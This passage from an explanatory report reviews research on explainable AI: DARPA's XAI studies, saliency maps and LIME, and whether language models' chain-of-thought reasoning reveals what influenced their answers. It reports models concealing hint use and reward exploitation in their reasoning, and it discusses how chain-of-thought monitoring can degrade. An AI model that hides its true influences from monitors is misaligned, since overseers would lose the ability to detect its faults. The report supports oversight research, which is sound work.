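An evaluator could learn more from the same chart by running a simulation with a second column of trucks, where the computer can calculate the reward the aircraft actually earns. If the chart showed a large predicted reward for keeping the convoy in frame but the actual reward was zero, the evaluator would know that something was wrong.

### What people learned from the reward bars

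Anderson and colleagues showed the components as colored bars to 124 people, mostly students at Oregon State. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies.

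The researchers compared four groups. The control group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps (heat maps of the game), a third also saw reward bars, and the fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

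People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group did (p = 0.005), but neither kind of explanation produced a significant improvement on its own. When the researchers combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086). The bars seem to have helped, but the evidence is strongest for using both.

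The results for predictions were less encouraging, with accuracy varying widely from one decision to the next and no group improving during the session. When the agent did something counterintuitive, no group did better than random guessing. At three other decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. Some of those with both explanations had tried to take account of everything on the screen, while people in the control group had guessed correctly with a simple rule, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Participants had at least eight minutes for each decision, far more than an operator would have in the middle of an engagement.

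The descriptions earned points for four basic ideas, one of which was that the agent tries to maximize its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen reward bars. This is limited evidence that the bars helped people understand the agent's goal, because the tutorial had introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score. The researchers also assumed that the agent's goal was its specified objective, since they counted that as the correct answer.

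The most interesting result concerns an unplanned fault in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even in many cases where it was about to attack an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training, when the agent sometimes chose actions at random and hit its own side. Its estimates included penalties for such accidents in the future, and they stayed the same after training, when the random actions stopped. The agent appeared never to attack an ally unless it had no other option, so its choice of targets gave little sign of the problem. Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

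This is evidence that an explanation can expose a learned error that is hard to see in behavior, which is what an evaluator needs. However, the agent had misestimated a penalty that the designers had named, and the error was visible because the explanation showed harm to allies in separate bars. Only eight of the 124 participants found it, and the researchers caution that their results might not hold for more complex games.

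### Reviewing an agent as the Army reviews soldiers

The Oregon State team also tried giving people a procedure for assessing AI agents. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts the after-action reviews that the US Army has used since the 1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A facilitator sets the rules and tells the assessor the agent's objective. For each decision or group of decisions, the assessor says what should happen, watches what does happen and suggests why, then sees the agent's explanation. The assessor also says what the agent should have done differently, and draws general lessons at the end.

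A facilitator can tell soldiers and assessors what a training mission was meant to achieve, and the soldiers will usually have been trying to achieve it. With a trained agent, the facilitator can state only the specified objective. Reviewers then assume that the agent has learned this objective and look for mistakes in how the agent pursues it.

In the first study, 11 students reviewed an agent that played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Each side had two bases, one at the end of a top lane and one at the end of a bottom lane, and tried to destroy one of the enemy's. The explanation was a tree diagram of the moves the agent had considered, the enemy's likely replies and the resulting situations. Many participants said the procedure helped them organize their thinking. But several became sure they knew the agent's long-term plan, and one felt "certain" that it was trying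 to destroy the enemy's bottom base. The diagram could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two states ahead. A person who sees part of an agent's reasoning may infer a goal that explains it, whether or not the agent has that goal.

In a second study with 22 people, some participants saw only the agent's possible actions and a value for each, while others also saw the situations it predicted. Those who saw the predictions made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. They could also catch the agent's mistakes, such as when it expected an attack in the bottom lane and one came in the top lane. Participants who saw only the actions and values mostly disagreed with the agent's strategy. The numbers are small, but predictions have the advantage that people can check them against what happens next.

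Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran a controlled test with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations, which contained ten known bugs. The 33 participants who also followed the review procedure found 23 percent of the bugs on average, compared with 8 percent for the others. The group using the procedure submitted about twice as many reports, and their reports were somewhat more accurate, with an average precision of 18 percent against 12 percent.

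The comparison suggests that explanations do little for people who have no method for examining them. It does not show which part of the procedure helped, because the people who followed it also spent more time, answered more questions and had to finish each row of the diagram before moving on. They still missed most of the bugs, even though the researchers had exaggerated some to make them easier to find. Participants could spend up to 40 minutes on a single decision, so the method is better suited to evaluators working between missions than to operators during a mission.

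The bugs were errors in the agent's predictions, half about what would happen next in the game and half about who would win. The researchers had looked for predictions that were objectively wrong, such as a damaged base regaining its health, which the game's rules don't allow. This gave them a reliable list to score people against. But an agent can have the wrong objective without making any such errors. For example, an aircraft following the wrong convoy can correctly predict where every truck on the road will be.

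### What the program's managers concluded

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) published a retrospective on the program in the journal *Applied AI Letters*. Its authors include both of the program's managers and Eric Vorm, who had taken over the evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory, so the account comes from the people in charge. They count about 12,700 participants in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked on their own, for example through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk.

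DARPA originally planned to compare the teams on common test problems in the second phase. The managers dropped this plan because they thought trying a variety of approaches on many kinds of problem would be more valuable. The evaluators instead developed a system for scoring the design of the user studies, covering areas such as the task, the choice of participants and the analysis. This probably improved the experiments, but the scores measured how well a team tested its explanations, so a team could score highly even if its explanations failed the test. Without common problems, the results can't show which of the three approaches works best or how much explanations help in general.

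The psychology team began with a literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, in which Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) examined what makes a good explanation and urged AI researchers to report their experiments as fully as psychologists do. DARPA had also wanted a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be, which Gunning and colleagues call "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation can change users' understanding, and through it their performance and trust. These models helped researchers decide what to measure, but developers still have to test a new explanation on people to know whether it works.

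The managers were more hopeful about the assumed trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation at the end than at the start. They found evidence that explainability can improve a system's performance. They suggest this is because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information to learn from, which can lead it to represent the world better. They add that this may not always be true. They also conclude that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

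Gunning and colleagues highlight a finding from the University of California, Berkeley, that a system's ability to take advice from its user increased trust more than explanations alone did. This gave new importance to correction, which DARPA had treated as optional in 2016. But more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and following advice is limited evidence of what a system has learned. The convoy aircraft, for example, might obey an instruction to turn back to the designated trucks and then drift toward the next large column it saw.

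The teams' software and papers went into a public collection, the XAI Toolkit (XAITK). Its entry *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)* presents the Oregon State tool as a way to find the decision that lost a game, or bugs in an agent's reasoning. It calls the benefits "believed to be domain-independent", but the studies by Dodge and Khanna tested the procedure on only one custom game.

The retrospective also discusses the fears about AI in 2015, when DARPA was planning the program and the press was full of speculation about superintelligence and a coming "AI apocalypse". By 2021, in the managers' view, these fears had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". This was their opinion, since the program's studies did not investigate the question. That view can't explain the choice of measures, which DARPA had proposed in 2016, but it may help explain why the managers didn't treat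 the missing question about objectives as unfinished work. Even if those fears were exaggerated, a more ordinary problem can still occur, such as an aircraft learning to follow the wrong trucks.

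## Do the explanations match what the model actually computes?

The reward bars from Oregon State showed people numbers that the agent used to choose its actions. Most explanations for operators are post hoc, so they may look sensible without matching what the model computes. Two well-known post hoc methods for image classifiers are gradient heat maps and LIME. Language models can also generate written reasons for their outputs, and researchers have tested whether those reasons are what actually produced the outputs.

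### Gradient heat maps

An image reaches a network as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The network turns the list into a score for each label it can assign, such as "truck" or "tank". A gradient heat map shows how sensitive one of these scores is to each pixel. A program makes the map in three steps:

1. It runs the image through the network and selects the score to explain, usually that of the winning label.
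2. It works backward through the layers to calculate how much that score would change if each pixel alone became slightly brighter.
3. It colors each pixel by the size of the result, so that the most sensitive areas stand out.

For an image *x* with score S(x), pixel *i* gets the value ∂S/∂xᵢ, the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. A value of 0.3 means that raising the pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.003.

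In the linear model that predicts salaries, the gradient for schooling is 2,000 dollars a year for everyone and holds for changes of any size. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and holds only for small changes, so a map of one photograph doesn't show what the score would be if the truck were gone. The map can also be faint over the pixels that determined the label, because once a score has leveled off, a slight change to any pixel hardly affects it.

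*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants meant to correct such problems. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image with random noise added, which makes the result less speckled.

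### LIME

LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, takes a different approach. It never looks inside the model. It makes many altered copies of one input, records how the model responds to each, and fits a simple model to the responses. This simple model is called a surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which works like this for an image:

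1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches grayed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are present, using only a limited number of patches.
6. Show the user the patches with the largest positive weights.

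In the fifth step, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here *z* is an altered copy, *f*(*z*) is the real model's score for it, *g*(*z*) is the surrogate's prediction and π(z) is the copy's weight. The method works on any model that somebody can run, but it takes time. In 2016 it took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, Google's image network, which would be far too slow for an operator during an engagement.

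Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME is faithful by using it on models simple enough that they already knew which words mattered. These models classified product reviews and used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words. This is good evidence that LIME can find which features a model uses, but a full explanation would also show what the model does with them.

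### A model that needs two features at once

Suppose that a model labels a vehicle as a missile launcher only if it detects both a launch tube and a radar mast. It outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If we fit a straight-line surrogate to the four possible inputs and count them equally, the best fit is:

score = 0.5 × tube + 0.5 × mast − 0.25

| Tube | Mast | Model's output | Surrogate's prediction |
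|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |

The surrogate is off by 0.25 every time, so its squared errors add up to 0.25. The model's outputs have an average of 0.25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.75. The surrogate therefore explains 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds, of the variance.

An operator who saw these weights would reasonably conclude that a tube and a mast each count for something alone, but the model gives nothing to either one without the other. If an enemy hid the mast under a tarpaulin, the score would drop to zero, which the operator would not expect from a feature that seems to be worth half. The weights are the best linear fit to the four inputs, but a sum of separate contributions can't express that both features are required. LIME would also score perfectly here on the product-review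 test, because it would name both features that matter.

LIME doesn't count all inputs equally, and this affects the line it fits. Suppose it is explaining an image with both features and ignores the input with neither. A line can then fit the other three inputs exactly, with a weight of 1 for each feature and an intercept of −1. The line correctly predicts that removing either feature from the image lowers the score to zero, but it predicts −1 for a vehicle with neither, a score the model never gives. The explanation therefore depends on how large a neighborhood LIME considers. It also depends on which copies LIME happens to draw, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

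Gradient methods have a similar difficulty. They require a version of the model that also accepts values between 0 and 1, for example one that computes the score as tube × mast. When both features are fully present, the plain gradient is 1 for each, because reducing either one slightly lowers the score by the same amount. Integrated gradients give 0.5 to each, because they divide the total score of 1 between the two features. Both results are correct measures of slightly different things, but the operator can't tell from either one that the model needs both features.

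Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result. In the launcher example, an operator who saw a fit of two thirds would at least know that something was missing. They also point out that explanations made of patches can't account for some behavior. For example, no patch can explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the model is responding to the color of the whole image.

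### What happens to the maps when the network knows nothing

Adebayo and colleagues looked for a much more serious failure, in which a heat map does not depend on what the network has learned. If the map does depend on it, destroying what the network learned should change the map.

In their first test, they took Inception v3, which recognizes objects in photographs, and replaced its learned parameters with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output toward the input and making new maps at each stage. They did the same with smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. In their second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Because these labels had nothing to do with the images, the network could only memorize them. They then compared its maps with those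 from a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomizing the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Sensitivity of the score to features in a late layer of the network | The map changed |
| Gradient × input | Each pixel's gradient times its value | Positive and negative areas changed, but the object stayed visible |
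| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up as the image fades in | Positive and negative areas changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values discarded on the way back | The map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times Guided Backprop | The map hardly changed |

Guided Backprop produced almost the same picture for a trained network and for one full of random numbers. Its output doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone find a fault in the network. The two methods in the middle of the table are harder to judge. Both multiply by the input image, so a person could still make out a bird in their maps after the researchers had randomized several parts of the network. In the second test, which used a network trained on shuffled labels, Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could well mistake the maps for real explanations.

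They also compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The edge detector's output looked very similar to some of the maps, and the edges often fell on whatever seemed relevant to the label. People expect a classifier to rely on the truck, so an outline of the truck looks like an explanation. This is what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by plausibility without faithfulness.

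Later work has made the verdict on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the first test depend on the images. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that object. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed on these images, and the paper concludes that such tests give no reason to prefer one over the other. It also notes that nobody knows what the "correct" map for a network would be. The 2018 tests can still rule out a method for a particular network and set of images. Passing them shows only that a method's maps depend on the network's parameters, and the maps could still misrepresent how the network uses the pixels.

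All these tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the user, but people can manipulate explanations to hide a model's faults.

### False cues that nobody suspects

Evaluators usually want explanations so they can find models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons. In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to label animals on snow as wolves. They then showed ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow that it had called a wolf, to 27 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier. After all 27 saw LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

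This is evidence that an explanation can expose a false cue, but the students had help that an evaluator may not have. The ten photographs included animals on the "wrong" background, and nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted false cues in the training images, so they knew what each faulty model relied on. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate age, for example, they put a hospital's tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty. The other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the label they had paired with that cue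 more than 85 percent of the time. For the comparison models, which did not have the fault, the figure was below 10 percent.

The researchers tried four kinds of heat map, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. They also tried TCAV, which measures how much a user-defined concept affects the output, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the heat maps highlighted the tag. They also tended to highlight it when the model was sound and ignored it, so a user could easily raise a false alarm. On images without the tag, the maps had nothing to highlight, so an evaluator who examined clean X-rays and had never thought of hospital tags would get no useful warning. TCAV was better at avoiding false alarms and could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes, but only if somebody had defined them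 as concepts to test. Neither method reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

On clean images, the heat maps from faulty and sound models were not very alike. In the tests with the tag, the similarity was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for three of the four kinds of map, where 1 means identical. The maps therefore contained some trace of the fault. But the researchers could see this because they had a sound model to compare with, whereas an evaluator normally has one model and doesn't know whether it is sound.

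Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only a faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw one of the three kinds of explanation, but were not warned about false cues, gave it a median of 3. The explanations made people less willing to recommend the faulty classifier but did not lead them to reject it, and those who saw the ranking of training images rated a sound classifier about the same. Only the group that was warned and used TCAV gave the faulty classifier a median of 2.

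In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective after all. Even if so, an evaluator has to find out which methods work for the kind of model and cue in question.

The aircraft that follows the largest group of vehicles instead of its designated convoy would be a difficult case for any of these methods. A heat map can single out a hospital tag because the tag occupies its own corner of the X-ray, but the size of a group has no location apart from the vehicles in it. A heat map that highlights the vehicles therefore looks the same whether the network responds to their number or to the operator's mark. TCAV might do better, but someone would first have to suspect that the network responds to group size.

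### Models that need no separate explanation

One response is to build models that people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin proposed this for high-stakes decisions in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Rudner and Toner cite her article in support of their preference for simpler models.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues for this position. If a surrogate matched the original model completely, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the surrogate. A useful surrogate must therefore differ from the original, so either it is unfaithful somewhere or nobody knows how faithful it is. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because the model is its own explanation. In the launcher example, the rule "tube and mast" is shorter than the surrogate's equation and is true of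 every input.

The argument works best against the claim that an explanation is perfectly faithful, which few people make. An approximation can be good enough for a particular purpose, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, provided somebody has measured how good it is. Afroogh and colleagues also complain that DARPA's program pushed post hoc methods into the mainstream and treated interpretable models as something of an afterthought. That is a little unfair to the program, which included interpretable models as one of its three approaches.

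The practical disagreement is over whether using an interpretable model means giving up accuracy. DARPA assumed that models that are easier to explain are less accurate. If that is true for recognizing vehicles in poor light, a commander must choose between a more accurate model and one whose explanations are certain to match what it computes. If it isn't, there is little justification for using the opaque model. Interpretability also has limits. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that nobody can follow a linear model in which thousands of features contribute to a prediction, even though every weight can be inspected.

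Researchers working on images have tried to reduce the trade-off. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. When its developers randomized its parameters, its maps changed considerably, as they should. An evaluator has one less thing to doubt, because the map comes from the classifier's own computation. But the map would still show only which patches mattered, so the convoy aircraft could pass inspection here too.

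### Explanations in a model's own words

Large language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The model uses this text as input when it generates the rest, so the reasoning can be part of how it reaches the answer. A chain of thought is therefore more plausibly faithful than a heat map added afterward. But a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer.

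In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning matches how they reach their answers. They added features to prompts to push models toward a particular answer, such as an answer attributed to an expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features regularly influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

Turpin and colleagues also designed a social bias task, with questions about people of different identities and added details about how each person behaved. The models could use these details to justify a biased choice. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) reused the task on 30 questions and compared how much each factor affected the answer with how much the explanation implied it did. Explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o consistently mentioned people's behavior, whether or not it had much effect on the answer. They left out identity,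 which did have an effect.

In their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and, when the hint changed the answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. According to Young, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so detail was not evidence of faithfulness. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning only modestly more faithful before the improvement leveled off. When training taught models to exploit hints to earn reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

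Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One kind claimed that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Hints changed a model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 percent of those cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

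These rates are much higher than Chen's. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8 percent where Chen and colleagues had found 39. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the company hosting the model may have updated it, and that his criteria for acknowledgment were broader. The criteria clearly matter, because two procedures in Young's own study gave different rates. For his main figures, Young used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale words and passed only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6 percent overall. For the hint about the professor, the two procedures gave 53.9 and 97.3 percent. Young did not have people label the cases by hand, so his study doesn't show which procedure was right.

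How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4 percent for hints about unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent for hints about the model's own previous answer. If an intelligence analyst mentions in a prompt that the commander believes a building is a weapons depot, the remark could change the assessment of a model that behaves like these, and the reasons it gives might refer only to the satellite images.

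By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their working text about 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent in their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a simpler possibility is that final answers are summaries, which leave things out. Either way, an operator who reads only the answer learns much less about what influenced it than an evaluator who can read the working text.

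### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Tests with hints may make reasoning text seem less useful than it is. A model can copy a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question without mentioning it, but if a model can't complete a long task without working through the steps in text, anything it plans may show up there. The relevant standard is monitorability, which is how well somebody who reads the reasoning can detect a problem. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that reasoning can be very informative in this way without being completely faithful. If a model that plans flights writes "the second column is larger, so turn toward it", an evaluator has found the fault, even if the text leaves out other things.

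There is also some evidence that reasoning models give more faithful explanations than their predecessors. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this as a fragile opportunity for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers did not design language models so that people could supervise them by reading their reasoning, and a change in how they build the models could remove this opportunity.

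*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures for tracking how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The paper finds that current models are typically monitorable on tasks that require a chain of thought, but that this isn't guaranteed to last. It advises developers not to train models to score well on the two measures, since the scores could then rise without the reasoning becoming more informative. The measures don't account for a model that behaves strategically and writes differently depending on the task or context.

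By October 2026 researchers had identified several ways monitorability might decline. Developers may penalize models for what a monitor finds in their reasoning, or accidentally let the reasoning affect the grades models receive in training. New model designs may also do more of their reasoning without writing it out. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists these causes, adds another, a reward function that fails to capture what the designers want, and reports some first steps toward a remedy. The added cause is a particular problem for evaluators because a badly specified reward can lead a system to pursue the wrong thing and may also make its reasoning less likely to reveal this.

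## Do explanations help operators trust a system the right amount?

An explanation helps operators only if it leads them to accept more of the system's right answers, reject more of its wrong ones, or both. Even an explanation that matches the model's computation exactly may not do this. Researchers have tested for this effect in many experiments, mostly with members of the public who signed up online. In several of the best-known experiments, people given explanations were more likely to follow the system even when it was wrong.

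### Comparing trust with performance

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so researchers have to measure both. A questionnaire measures only trust. Suppose two operators rate their trust in a target-recognition system at 4 out of 5, but one operator's system is right 90 percent of the time and the other's only 60 percent. At least one of them trusts their system too much or too little.

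Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had 15 people decide on loan applications with advice from two models, one about 90 percent accurate and the other about 65 percent. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 for people who saw no explanation and 4.22 for those who could query the model. Fifteen people are too few to establish an effect. Even in a much larger study, this rise in trust wouldn't show that the explanations had helped, because people should trust the less accurate model less. One statement that participants rated, "I can count on it to be correct all the time", was false of both models, so agreeing with it would have shown too much trust.

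Researchers have tried two ways to include performance in the comparison. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, think it is practically impossible to verify that trust exactly matches a system's trustworthiness, so they test whether people trust a good system more than a bad one. Their 196 online participants rated two image classifiers. The first scored 99 percent on one set of images and 80 percent on another, while the second scored 95 and 90 percent. People with calibrated trust should prefer the second, because a near-perfect score on one set can mean that a model has memorized those images. This tests what Lee and See call resolution, but it can't show whether people trust both systems too much.

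Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, instead measure the difference between people's trust ratings and the system's accuracy on the cases they saw. If a system is right in 12 of 15 cases (80 percent) and somebody rates their trust in it at 70 out of 100, the difference is 10 points. This assumes that 80 points of trust mean the same as 80 percent accuracy, which is open to question. Participants did seem to treat the two alike, since their trust ratings and accuracy estimates had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is the maximum.

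Appropriate reliance concerns people's decisions, so researchers have to count separately how people respond to the system's right and wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. A study can measure more if people give their own answer before they see the system's. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) does this and reports two rates. Positive AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to the system's right one. Positive self-reliance is how often people who started with the right answer keep it when the system is wrong.

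### An example with 100 vehicles

Suppose analysts sort 100 vehicles into military and civilian with the help of a system that labels 80 of them correctly. There are only two labels, so an analyst who rejects a wrong label always ends up with the right one. The table uses invented numbers to compare the analysts' work with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
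| Right labels accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 79 |
| Underreliance | 20% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 85% |

With explanations, the analysts get 79 vehicles right instead of 74, but they catch only 3 of the system's errors instead of 10. In a study that reported only accuracy, the explanations would count as a success. Even with explanations, the analysts would have done slightly better by accepting every label, since the system alone gets 80 right.

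Whether the explanations are worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With explanations, the analysts reject fewer right labels (4 instead of 16) but accept more wrong ones (17 instead of 10). If accepting a wrong label does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations raise the total harm from 16 + 3 × 10 = 46 to 4 + 3 × 17 = 55.

The result also depends on how good the system is. Let *p* be the share of vehicles that it labels correctly. If the analysts keep accepting right and wrong labels at the same rates, their accuracy is:

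without explanations: 0.80*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*)

with explanations: 0.95*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is 0.7, so the explanations raise the analysts' accuracy if the system is right more than 70 percent of the time and lower it if the system is right less often. If the enemy changed its camouflage and the system's accuracy fell to 60 percent, the analysts would get 68 vehicles right without explanations and 63 with them. Real analysts might notice the drop and become more careful, but those who rarely catch an error are less likely to notice.

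### Seeing how the model works

An explanation might fail because it misrepresents the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using linear models, which are fully described by their weights. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its estimate. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. For almost all the apartments, everyone received the same estimate, so differences in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

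In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its estimates, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was too high. Although the weight that caused the mistake was on their screens, people who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, produced the same result.

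Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people so much to look at that they failed to notice when an apartment was unusual. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message flagging unusual apartments, and for them seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage. Warning an operator that a case is unusual may therefore be more useful than explaining how the model works. But giving that warning requires knowing which cases are unusual, and in the experiment the researchers had chosen them.

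The first experiment also shows why a questionnaire can't measure reliance. People who saw the simple, transparent model rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the complex black box rated theirs. Yet their own estimates were just as far from the model's. This small difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

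### Explanations and the system's mistakes

In many studies that seem to show a benefit from explanations, the AI alone was much better than the people it was helping. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several. In one, people working alone spotted fake reviews 51.1 percent of the time. With the AI's help they reached 74.6 percent, but the AI alone reached 87 percent. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will make them more accurate, so the improvement doesn't show that they learned when to disagree.

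Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants, all online workers, either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was correct on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a passage highlighted by LIME or a person for the reviews, and a short written argument for the test questions.

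On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 percent of the time, better than people or the AI alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the AI's answer gave 88 percent, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores on the other tasks either, even when a person had picked the passages to highlight or written the arguments.

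The average combined gains and losses. On the beer reviews and test questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the example with 100 vehicles. But on the book reviews, people who saw such an explanation did about 5 percent better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people easily noticed most of the AI's mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less.

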